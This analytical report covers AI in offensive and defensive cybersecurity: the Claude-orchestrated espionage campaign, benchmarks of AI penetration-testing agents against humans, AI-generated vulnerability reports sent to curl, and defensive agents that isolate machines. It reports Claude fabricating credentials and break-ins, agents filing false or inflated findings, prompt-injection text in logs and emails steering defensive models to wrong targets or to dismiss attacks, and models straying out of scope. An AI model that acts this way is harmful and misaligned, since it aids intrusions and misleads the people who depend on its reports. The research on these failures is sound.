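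Claude still saved the operators a lot of work, despite its errors. In sworn testimony in December 2025, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies advanced risks from AI, gave a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He also said that hallucinations limited the campaign's effectiveness because the operators had to spend more time on validation.

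### What Anthropic has not disclosed

Anthropic has not said how many of the reported logins worked, how many claimed break-ins were false, or which phases had the most errors. Its accounts of how often the errors occurred also differ. According to the web summary, Claude "occasionally" hallucinated credentials, while Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the models hallucinated frequently.

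The CyberScoop article *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for coming forward but listed other gaps. Outsiders do not know how often people had to intervene, how reliable the outputs were, which tasks the AI accelerated, or which ones ordinary tools could have done as well.

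Defenders also complained that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. Investigators usually include these in their reports so that other organisations can search their own records for the same intruder. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that without them other organisations could not find out whether the group had attacked them too. Jeremy Kirk, an analyst at the security company Intel 471, told Information Age that Anthropic's report had none of the usual components of an intrusion report and that he would like to hear from one of the 30 targets.

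Klein responded in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others with which it has agreements. That may well protect more networks than it sounds, but the public account still depends on Anthropic's word. Later references to the campaign don't change this much. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks widely used by security teams, cites Anthropic's own report for each technique it lists, so it isn't independent confirmation.

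Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accusing Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic did have policies to promote, and Graham used the same testimony to argue for keeping American restrictions on chip exports to China. That is a reason to want corroboration, but it is hardly evidence that the campaign was invented. Anthropic's account also includes passwords that Claude made up, a detail the company would probably have left out if it were inventing a story to advertise its model.

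The attribution to China is also in dispute, though a different culprit would not change how the work was divided between Claude and its operators. Anthropic bases the attribution on the group's infrastructure, its choice of targets and its habits, such as keeping office hours, taking lunch breaks and observing Chinese public holidays. The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* reports that China's foreign ministry said Anthropic had made the accusation without evidence. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them, and wondered whether they had wanted the publicity. Graham's explanation was that the American models were the best available.

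### Few successes and familiar methods

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) asks whether removing people from an attack is useful if so few attempts succeed, and whether a more traditional campaign would have done better. Murray suggests that the fabricated results may explain the low success rate.

Nobody can say how the campaign compares with a traditional one, because there is no figure for how often skilled people would have got into the same 30 organisations. It got into four of them, or about 13%, which would be a very poor result for a penetration tester but might be a good one for a spy agency whose targets included major technology companies and governments. If one operator really did the work of ten people, the result should also be compared with what that operator could have achieved without Claude.

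Other sceptics said there was nothing new in the campaign. A vice president at the security company Palo Alto Networks told Information Age that he and his colleagues saw such attacks every day. Anthropic agrees with them about the methods. The group relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools, and Graham testified that it used no fundamentally new techniques.

People disagree about whether it matters that the campaign used familiar tools. Guru and colleagues compared 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and scored each from 0 to 100 for risk. GTG-1002 received 100, although the 30 techniques it used were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. They think the group stood out because it had built a system in which Claude could link one stage of an attack to the next and choose the next move itself. Anthropic designed the score and applied it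 to its own case, so the result cannot settle the disagreement. But the point about linking stages is reasonable, and the use of familiar tools does not refute it.

### What the 80 to 90% measures

The 80-90% figure for AI's share of the campaign is the most quoted number in the case and the hardest to interpret. Anthropic based it on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* points out that the full report applies the percentage to tactical operations, while the web summary applies it to the whole campaign. In Graham's testimony, it is a share of tasks.

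Claude accounts for about 95% of the time spent, using the midpoints of the ranges in Anthropic's two examples. The share would be lower if it included building the system that ran Claude, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part of the operation and was done by people. Anthropic could also see only what passed through Claude, so it would have had little sign of operators testing a doubtful password by hand or reading stolen files to judge their value. The estimate therefore probably understates the human work, especially the careful validation that Anthropic describes.

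Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked in Ars Technica why the models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when everyone else has to put up with flattery, refusals and hallucinations. This partly misreads the figure, which is the share of the work that Claude did, not the share it did correctly. Anthropic says the attackers got hallucinations too. A plausible explanation for why they still got so much out of Claude is the system they built around it, which broke the work into small tasks and kept track of the results between them.

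A percentage like this also gives every task the same weight. Choosing to attack a particular government agency is one decision, while probing its computers may take thousands. If all 30 attacks had run to the end, with four to six human decisions in each, people would have made 120 to 180 decisions. They probably made fewer, since most attacks failed. Those decisions included whom to attack and whether to break in, so although it is fair to say that Claude did most of the work, saying that it ran 90% of the campaign is misleading.

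### Whether fabrication still stands in the way

Anthropic concluded in 2025 that hallucination "remains an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". A year later, Google described an operation that it believes had no human in the loop at any stage (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Hallucination therefore does not prevent full autonomy in at least some kinds of attack.

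Models had improved in the meantime, but attackers had also found ways to catch false results without human review. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal whose agents retested whether each finding gave working access before adding it to their report. An invented password fails such a test within seconds and never reaches the operator. A political hacker had agents vet findings from different AI models, which is a weaker check because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

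In the cases Anthropic examined in 2026, people still chose the targets and reviewed the results, even where agents did nearly everything in between. One reason may be that a login attempt can test stolen credentials but can't show whether a stolen document is worth having. Anthropic's explanation is that people have kept the decisions that matter most to them. Both explanations could be true, but Anthropic's would apply even if the models never made anything up.

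The later cases also weaken doubts that an operation like GTG-1002's was possible. Anthropic found state spies, criminals and lone activists working the same way, and Google reported something even more autonomous. But these cases don't corroborate Anthropic's figures for the 2025 campaign.

False results also persist. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two weaknesses on October 21, 2026, hundreds of supposed methods for exploiting them appeared within days. Otto writes that most did not work and were probably AI-generated. This hardly matters to a criminal who tries every method on every vulnerable website, because he loses almost nothing when an attempt fails and soon learns which methods work. It matters more to a group spying on 30 chosen organisations, which has fewer chances and may alert its targets with each failed attempt.

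## AI agents and human testers on a live university network

Anthropic has never said how many of Claude's reports to the spies were false. A month after Anthropic's account of the campaign came out, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) published counts of false reports from AI agents and human testers on the same network, in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*.

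The network belonged to the computer science department of a large research university. It had about 8,000 machines in 12 address blocks, seven open to the internet and five reachable only through the university's private connection. Ten professional penetration testers each received $2,000 and an ordinary student account, and had about ten hours of working time over four days.

The researchers gave the same job to six existing agent set-ups and to two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS is a scaffold, the software that organises a model's work. A supervisor model hands out tasks to sub-agents, and a triage module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout. The other, called "mixed", rotated the supervisor role among models from three companies and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both versions ran for 16 hours, and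 the researchers scored the first ten.

The human testers and the agents had to stay within the listed addresses and avoid destroying data or knocking out services. A researcher acted as the human on the loop, watching each agent the whole time and able to kill the program, shut down its machine or cut its connection. The university's IT staff also watched the network's logs. Lin and colleagues saw no out-of-scope or unsafe actions from any participant. However, the IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked, so the study does not show whether a real defender would have caught the people or the agents.

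### Scores without a penalty for being wrong

Each valid finding earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus points for difficulty. Participants earned *D* + *E* difficulty points for exploiting a weakness and *D* − 0.2*E* for only confirming that it was there, where *D* is how hard the weakness was to detect and *E* is how hard it was to exploit. A critical weakness earned 8 points for severity, so if *D* and *E* were both 3, it was worth 14 points with a working attack and 10.4 without one.

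| Participant | Place | Score | Submitted | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten human testers | 1st to 13th | 25.4 to 111.4 | 71 | 69 (97%) |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2nd | 95.2 | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7th | 53.2 | 11 | 6 (55%) |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11th | 38.6 | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14th | 23.6 | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15th | 19.4 | 5 | 4 (80%) |

The other three agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while still gathering information. ARTEMIS never refused, although it ran on the same models as the two that did, so the refusals depended on the scaffold and its instructions as well as on the model.

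The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, but a small change in scoring could have moved it out of second place. It finished 5.2 points ahead of the next tester, about half the average score for one of its findings. Invalid submissions also carried no penalty. With a deduction of three points for each, ARTEMIS would have come third, behind a tester whose eight submissions were all valid. According to an appendix, the team designed a second version of the scaffold after comparing ARTEMIS with that tester. If this was the version that placed second, it benefited from what the team had learned from one of its competitors.

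The version of the agent that cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional, ran on GPT-5, came seventh and was wrong nearly half the time. The mixed version, which came second, cost $59 an hour. The study's summary gives the $18 figure close to the second-place result, so readers could wrongly connect the two. Neither figure includes the researcher who watched the agent. Paying that researcher a tester's wage would bring the cheaper version to $78 an hour.

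### What the agents got wrong and what they missed

Some invalid submissions were duplicates. Excluding those, one of the 71 human submissions (1.4%) described a weakness that wasn't real, compared with six of the 22 from the two ARTEMIS versions (27%).

Lin and colleagues describe one type of false positive. ARTEMIS tried a default password on a web page and reported that it had logged in because it received the code that normally means a request has succeeded. The server had rejected the password and sent back the login page, and the code meant only that this page had loaded. Anyone looking at a browser would have seen the login form again.

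In the list of findings, three of the GPT-5 version's four false positives concerned web pages made with Streamlit, a data-publishing tool. The agent reported the pages as exposed, but the assessors saw no weakness. Both of the mixed version's false positives were claims of access, one to a database and one to several of the department's systems. The agent had rated their severity as high and critical, so an IT department would have had to drop other work to investigate them. All six false positives had passed ARTEMIS's own triage.

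Eight of the ten people found that they could take over a Windows machine through a device that shows its screen in a web browser. ARTEMIS, which was bad at using graphical pages, looked the device up online, reported some lesser configuration faults and moved on. The researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They conclude that it had trouble recognising where to look rather than carrying out an attack. It tended to miss the target weakness in the runs where it submitted the most findings, probably because it moved on from a machine once it had found anything there.

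ARTEMIS's preference for text sometimes helped. Both versions got into an old server that the human testers had given up on because modern browsers won't open its management page. People also forget leads. One of the best testers noted that a directory server was worth a later look but never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS immediately sent a sub-agent to follow up such leads.

### More agents, more of both

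ARTEMIS had up to eight sub-agents working at once, and an organisation could run ten copies of the whole system. Extra copies add both true and false findings. New true findings become rarer as later runs repeat those already on the list, because the number of real weaknesses is limited, but the number of possible false findings has no such limit.

Suppose a network has 20 weaknesses, and each run has a 30% chance of finding any given one and produces five false reports. If the runs are independent, *n* runs find on average 20 × (1 − 0.7^*n*) weaknesses and produce 5*n* false reports.

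| Runs | True findings | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| 3 | 13 | 15 | 47% |
| 10 | 19 | 50 | 28% |

Real runs are not independent. If every copy wrongly flags the same Streamlit pages, the organisation can merge the reports and check them once, so correlated errors take less work here than scattered ones. But copies with the same blind spots also miss the same weaknesses, so the number of true findings levels off sooner.

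The scaffold affects which of these happens. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) ran several agents three times each on practice applications with 108 known weaknesses. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, combining the three runs nearly doubled the share of weaknesses found by an agent called Strix, which stayed fairly precise. PentAGI, another agent using the same model, accumulated so many false reports that its combined result scored below its average single run on a measure that gives precision more weight than coverage. Most of the team work for Ethiack, a company that sells such testing, but neither agent is theirs.

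### When a cheap finding is expensive

Someone has to check every report, correct or not. If a report costs *r* to produce and *c* to check, and a share *p* of reports is correct, each correct report costs (*r* + *c*) / *p* on average.

This example compares a human tester with two copies of the cheaper ARTEMIS, each working for ten hours. The tester earns $60 an hour and submits seven findings, all valid, which is about the average in the university study. Each copy of ARTEMIS gets the results it had in that study, with the generous assumption that the two find different things. Checking each report takes four hours, also at $60 an hour.

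| | One tester | Two cheap agents |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $600 | $364 |
| Reports | 7 | 22 |
| True findings | 7 | 12 |
| Cost of checking | $1,680 | $5,280 |
| Total | $2,280 | $5,644 |
| Cost per true finding | $326 | $470 |

The agents find five more weaknesses than the human tester and cost less up front, but the organisation ends up paying two and a half times as much. Checking the ten invalid reports alone costs $2,400, more than the total cost of the tester. Adding a second tester who found different weaknesses would bring the testers' total to 14 for $4,560, which is more weaknesses than the agents find, at a lower total cost.

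The agents cost less per true finding if checking each report takes less than about 66 minutes. A check may be that quick when the report includes a good demonstration that the receiver can rerun, but not when it contains a vague claim about a complicated system. The five extra weaknesses, at $673 each, may also be worth the money if one of them would have let in an attacker. For an organisation that cannot find a second tester, the alternative to the agents is no additional testing.

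Another agent could filter out the false reports first. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested this on alarms from conventional code scanners. The best combination, which used Claude Sonnet 4, discarded 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities, or 22%. It discarded under 3% of the real cases in several common types where a program trusts malicious input, but more than three quarters of those involving weak encryption. If a filter with the same 22% loss removed four in five of the invalid reports in the example above, the agents' cost per true finding would fall to about $330, nearly the same as the tester's, but the organisation would never learn about almost three of the 12 weaknesses.

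### Who pays when the reports go to strangers

In the example, the organisation that runs the agents also checks their reports. When someone runs an agent on another person's software and sends them the reports, the sender pays about $17 to produce each one and the receiver pays to check it. If the receiver offers bug bounties, which are rewards for finding real weaknesses, the sender can profit even when most of the reports are wrong. If one report in 20 is correct, a reward of about $330 covers the sender's costs.

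The curl project, which develops a free program for transferring data over the internet, had this problem. The program runs in phones, cars and televisions, and the project estimates that there are about thirty billion copies in all. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes how reports were checked in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). A security team of seven assessed each report, which took from hours to several days and usually required more than one member.

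In 2024, about 15% of the reports described a real vulnerability. By early July 2025, only about 5% did, and about a fifth of all submissions were "AI slop" (Stenberg, 2025). His slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describe one such report. The function it named as the cause did not exist, and the crash and debugging record offered as proof were made up. Claude made the same error when it invented break-ins, but this false report went to a stranger who had not asked for it.

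If each report takes four hours to check, the fall from 15% to 5% in the share of reports that are real raises the checking time per real vulnerability from 27 hours to 80. The true increase was probably smaller, because the team could dismiss many bad reports quickly.

Stenberg tried several defences, according to the news site LWN. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked better, but not well enough. curl ended its bounty on February 1, 2026.

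The fabricated reports then almost disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported in April that 15 to 16% of reports were again confirmed as vulnerabilities, and that many of the others now identified real bugs. Ending the reward may have helped, but maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend, so better models are probably the larger cause.

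The work did not shrink, because there were so many more reports. In mid-2025 curl received about two a week, of which roughly 1.9 were not vulnerabilities. By May 2026 it received more than one a day, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). At seven a week and 15% confirmed, about six a week were not vulnerabilities, three times as many as before, even though the share confirmed had also tripled. Good reports also take longer to assess than nonsense. Stenberg was spending nearly all his days on reports, his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and he thought he might have to work less.

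During one week in October 2026, the curl project received about ten vulnerability reports a day (Stenberg's weekly email, October 24, 2026). It decided to handle all but the serious ones in public so that more people could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a weakness before users receive the fix. Part of the burden of checking has therefore shifted again, this time from the maintainers to everyone who uses curl.

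### Whether 2026 models have closed the gap

The models in the university study are now old. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) dates a marked improvement to around November 2025 and cites one testing agent whose success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the newer models. This figure measures the increase in what agents find but doesn't measure how often they are wrong.

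curl has received several scans from newer systems. In May 2026 a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of checking, the curl team accepted one, as Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, relates. One of the others was an ordinary bug, and three were limitations that curl's documentation already described.

Anthropic's automated scanning service sent a much longer list on November 5, with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

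| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The false-positive rate is 9% if any real bug counts as a success and 89% if only vulnerabilities do. The second rate is higher partly because the curl project had recently become stricter about what it accepts as a minor vulnerability. But the reports had claimed vulnerabilities, and the team had to treat each claim as real until it had checked. The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the weakness it described, so an agent with permission to install its own fixes might have introduced that weakness.

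Anthropic's figures for Mythos show a milder version of the same pattern. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 weaknesses in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as high or critical.

Newer models invent far fewer weaknesses in source code but still exaggerate the importance of what they find. Stenberg also complains about this exaggeration in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), and adds that human reporters are bad at judging importance too. His project can no longer compare the two, because every one of the hundreds of reports it received in the preceding months involved AI.

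Fabrication also persists where nobody checks before publishing, as the useless PHP exploits of October 2026 showed. An agent testing a live network, unlike one reading source code, cannot see why a server answered as it did. In the tests by Conde and colleagues, precision still varied widely between set-ups with 2026 models, and every set-up missed known weaknesses in a single run.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the university study. Forty testers each had eight hours on identical practice networks. Half could use Claude Code running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and half had no AI. Testers with AI averaged 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for those without, and an agent working alone made 22. But the agent never got beyond the outermost part of the network, while 13 of the 20 testers with AI did. The best individual score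 came from a tester without AI.

These totals include only findings the researchers could confirm, so they do not give a false-positive rate to compare with the university's 27% and 1.4%. The gap in precision on live networks may have narrowed since 2025, but there is no good measurement of it. In a survey by the same team, 75% of testers who used AI said they did substantial checking before building on its output.

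Yu and colleagues also measured attempts on systems outside the authorised scope, a kind of error the university study had not seen. Testers with the model made 505 such attempts, compared with eight by those without it and 73 by the agent alone. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505, but 15 of the 20 testers with the model went out of scope at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it. At the university, a researcher with a kill switch watched every step the agents took. In Yu and colleagues' study, the testers were in charge of the model and were supposed to keep it within scope themselves.

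## Defensive agents that cut machines off the network

In the university study, the IT staff let through actions they would normally have blocked. On an ordinary day they would have had to decide, from a few odd log entries, whether to isolate a machine immediately or investigate first. Isolating it may stop a healthy service that people need, but investigating can give a real intruder time to reach other machines. Companies already sell software that makes this choice without human approval.

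### When isolation pays

Isolating a machine immediately is worthwhile if

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the attack is real, *D* is the damage avoided by acting now instead of after an investigation, and *C* is the cost of interrupting a healthy machine. The interruption counts only against false alarms, because an analyst who confirmed an attack would isolate the machine anyway. Rearranged, the rule is to isolate when *p* is above *C* / (*C* + *D*).

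Suppose a hospital's software raises one alarm about an office laptop and another about the server that holds patient records. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, when a successful attack forces hospitals to work without their computers, the disruption lasts more than 24 days and costs $10 million on average, or about $17,000 an hour. Suppose also that an analyst needs half an hour to investigate, that a real intruder has a 2% chance of bringing down the hospital's systems in that time, and that a machine isolated by mistake stays off the network for four hours.

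| | Office laptop | Patient-records server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong isolation (*C*) | $200 | $70,000 |
| Damage avoided by acting now (*D*) | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Isolate if the chance of attack is above | 0.1% | 26% |

A faint suspicion is enough to justify isolating the laptop but not the server, even if an intruder would be equally dangerous on both. An intruder might do more damage on the server in half an hour, which would lower the server's threshold for isolation. Harm to patients from the outage would raise it. If the hospital puts the cost of four hours without patient records at $1 million, the threshold rises to 83%.

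*D* is easy to overstate because it should include only the expected loss that waiting adds. The full cost of an attack is $10 million, but waiting half an hour adds only $200,000 to the expected loss. Using the full cost in the formula makes immediate isolation look 50 times as valuable as it is. The rule also treats each machine separately, although the cost per machine rises with the number isolated. A hospital can spare one laptop for an afternoon but not 500.

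### The OpenSec experiment

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested how language models handle this choice. It simulates an office network under attack. The attacker, also a language model, follows a fixed path. After a phishing email arrives, the attacker uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, opens data and tries to send it out. The defending model can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block an internet domain or reset a user's account. The defender has 15 steps, and the attack continues unless the defender contains it. OpenSec scores containment by the actions the defender took, regardless of what it wrote in its report.

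Barnes ran four models for 40 episodes each. The fifth column below shows the share of episodes with a wrong action divided by the share with any action.

| Model | Acted in | First action at step | Wrong action in | Wrong action, if it acted | Actions taken after checking trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 4.1 | 82.5% | 83% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 9.0 | 65% | 70% | 54% |
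| Gemini 3 | 75% | 8.6 | 57.5% | 77% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 10.6 | 45% | 72% | 39% |

GPT-5.2 acted earliest, and in 82.5% of its episodes it took at least one action against something harmless. About seven in ten individual actions were still correct, with each of the four models averaging between 42 and 44 wrong actions for every 100 correct ones.

Barnes considers Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly calibrated because it waited longer and made mistakes in fewer episodes. Most of that advantage comes from acting less often. When it did act, it was about as likely as DeepSeek to target something harmless. It checked trustworthy evidence about the target before only 39% of its actions, hardly more often than GPT-5.2 did. In the other 37.5% of episodes, it took no action against the attacker, which OpenSec does not penalize.

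All the models identified the real threat correctly whenever they acted. Barnes concludes that they lacked restraint, and gives the example of a hypothetical model that classifies 94% of alerts correctly but acts on 97% of them. In terms of the rule above, classifying well means estimating *p* well. Acting well also requires knowing what each machine is worth to its users, and leaving machines alone when there is no evidence about them. A model that isolates the culprit's machine and two neighbouring ones can still name the right culprit in its report.

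The experiment is biased towards action. Every episode contains a real attack, so this design cannot measure how often the models would isolate machines on a quiet network, where nearly all alarms are false. The instructions also listed every containment tool and gave examples of how to use them, which may have encouraged the models to try them. Barnes gives the number of scenarios as both 20 and 40, did not test people on the same task, and used models now about a year old.

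Barnes also planted text in the emails and logs to steer the models towards the wrong targets, because real defenders have to read what attackers write. Barnes counted a model as misled when it acted on a name that appeared only in the planted text. Blunt commands to ignore previous instructions misled the models in at most 7% of cases. Text written to fit the incident misled Gemini 3 and DeepSeek in 15% of cases, Claude in 20% and GPT-5.2 in 25%. More elaborate or multilingual text worked in at most 10%. An attacker who cannot break into a server may therefore still be able to trick the defensive agent into disconnecting it.

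### Dismissing real attacks

Newer models can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss real attacks. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure, and had language models sort the alarms from conventional detectors. The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but Gemini 4 also dismissed every alert for 31% of the attacks that the detectors had caught, and a smaller, cheaper Gemini model did so for 44%. Canale's instructions warned the models that legitimate activity often looks suspicious, whereas Barnes had put them in the middle of an attack. Which mistake a model makes probably depends a good deal on such framing.

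Canale then compared two ways of responding to 73 simulated attacks, 34 of which never triggered an alarm. When a person reviewed every alert, the defence contained 32 attacks, in a median time of 28.7 minutes. When software isolated whatever the model confidently classified as malicious and closed alerts it classified as benign, the median fell to 8.9 minutes, but only 17 attacks were contained. The software reduced the alerts people had to review from 76 a day to six. It made 16 isolations a day, two of them wrong. One type of wrong isolation cut off an engineer who was fixing an incident. Requiring higher confidence reduced the wrong isolations to 1.3 out of 14 a day.

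The faster policy missed so many attacks mainly because it let the model close alerts. Isolating machines without approval did not cause the misses. A cautious organisation might therefore let an agent isolate a laptop without approval but require a person to approve closing a serious alert, although it would then need more reviewers.

Attackers can also encourage a defending model to dismiss attacks. In Canale's tests, a model playing the attacker added cover stories, such as a reference to a maintenance ticket, to text the defending model would read. This made Gemini 4 dismiss 17% of the attacks it would otherwise have passed on. The trick carries some risk, because most of the cover stories made the defending model call the case malicious.

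Canale's remedy was a fixed rule that sent the most serious alarms to people regardless of the model's assessment. With this rule and better detectors, the model had to decide on only 25 of 127 detected attacks, and Gemini 4 dismissed none of them. In three new simulations, it dismissed four of 23.

### Agents trained by reward

Before language models could do this work, most researchers trained defensive agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly plays through a simulated attack and learns which actions raise its score. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed the field with Britain's Alan Turing Institute after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They defined autonomous cyber defence systems as agents that compose their own course of action, and found none in operational use. One obstacle was that an agent trained on a simulated network has to work on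 a real one that differs from it.

Language models have an advantage here because they can read unfamiliar logs without retraining. According to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a defender built only from a language model matched the strongest reinforcement-learning agent entered in CAGE-2, a contest on a simulated network. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) combines the two approaches by having a language model propose several responses and compare their likely consequences. It reports plans 23% faster than those of other language models.

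A defensive agent can have a good plan and still fail to contain an attacker. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI defenders faced AI attackers on a cyber range, which is a practice network. The defenders contained the attack in one of four runs, 16 minutes after first noticing it. In another run, the defender blocked traffic in places that the attacker was not using.

Rewards also penalize mistakes, as the scoring rules did in DARPA's contests. OpenSec gives a point for each correct containment and deducts half a point for each wrong one, so an agent gains points on average by acting whenever its chance of being right is above one third. It also caps the deductions, so mistakes past the cap lose no more points. Barnes trained a small model on this reward. The model took a wrong action in 70% of episodes and a correct one in 47.5%, and submitted a report in only a quarter. Barnes thinks the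 model needed to study good examples before being trained by reward.

Under Canale's reward, a model scored better on average by dismissing any alert with less than a 40% chance of being an attack. Before training with this reward, a small model dismissed 36% of alerts about types of attack it had not seen. After training, it dismissed between 43% and 86% in all six runs. Canale suspects the model had learned the incentive, but increasing the penalty for dismissing an attack fivefold gave mixed results, so this explanation remains unproven.

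In the hospital example, the right threshold is 0.1% for one machine and 26% for another. A developer who builds a single threshold into the reward chooses it for every customer. Customers cannot easily correct it using the model's confidence ratings, because all of Canale's trained models gave 90% confidence for every answer.

### Automatic isolation on customers' networks

Nearly all the figures for software in daily use come from the companies that sell it. Microsoft's Defender can block accounts automatically, and in May 2026 the company announced a preview of automatic isolation for workstations. Microsoft says that Defender isolates a machine only when its confidence is high enough to maintain 99% precision. The company bases this figure on production data, in which software and experts together decide which detections were correct.

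At 99% precision, 100,000 isolations would include 1,000 mistakes. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the software misses, and because it is an average, the least certain isolations may be right much less often. Microsoft's accounts also omit the number of isolations that customers reversed. Even that number would miss some errors, because an isolation ends automatically after a set time, even if nobody has noticed it was wrong.

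By the rule above, 99% is far more certainty than a hospital needs before cutting off a laptop. It makes more sense for a vendor, because customers notice when the software cuts off a healthy machine but may never learn that it could have stopped an attack sooner.

Microsoft's showcase example is an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which Defender isolated a machine 128 seconds after the first serious alert. The software took 102 seconds to decide and 26 to act. Microsoft is inconsistent about when the malicious file was opened, placing it either in the same minute as that alert or some time in the hour before, and the 128 seconds don't include any delay between the opening and the alert. Still, a small security team would rarely have responded as quickly.

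Customers rated a related product less favourably. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes an agent that looks for attacks other detectors have missed. Customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts, a small share of the total, and found 80.1% correct. Many of the false alerts concerned harmless administrative work that looked like an attack. The agent only raises alerts, but if it had isolated a machine for each graded alert, about 217 isolations would have been wrong.

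In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a student paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Enriquez (2026) independently tested whether an attacker could turn Defender against its owner. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that Enriquez built a network with 18 accounts and simulated an attack that appeared to involve many of them. Defender disabled all 18, including the local administrator's, and nobody could use the network's login system.

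Each of these decisions may have been reasonable, because each account did look compromised. But together they caused the harm the attacker wanted, and the response was clearly disproportionate. The test used a tiny network and an attack designed to produce this result, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

Enriquez had also seen a milder version in a real company in spring 2025. An employee typed a password into a phishing site, and within minutes Defender disabled the account and restricted logins on several machines. The security team did not realise that its own software had done this. They mistook the growing number of restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the company's security leadership.

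Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but told CSO Online that customers should keep the feature on because switching it off materially increases their risk. It added that customers can exclude particular users and machines and reverse any action.

### One faulty update on 8.5 million machines

An outage in July 2024 shows how much damage one wrong defensive action can do when it reaches many organisations at once, although AI made no decision in it. The security company CrowdStrike sells software that watches customers' computers for attacks, and it frequently sends them new descriptions of suspicious behaviour. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, it sent out a faulty description that crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes later. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*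 (Doan and Day, 2024) reports that the update had by then reached about 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, which works out to more than 100,000 devices a minute.

The error was a small mismatch between the update's format, which had 21 fields, and the software on customers' machines, which supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the program that checked updates before release was designed as if the software supplied all 21, so it approved the faulty update. Several earlier updates had worked because they accepted anything in the last field, so their success was little evidence that an update requiring a specific value there would work.

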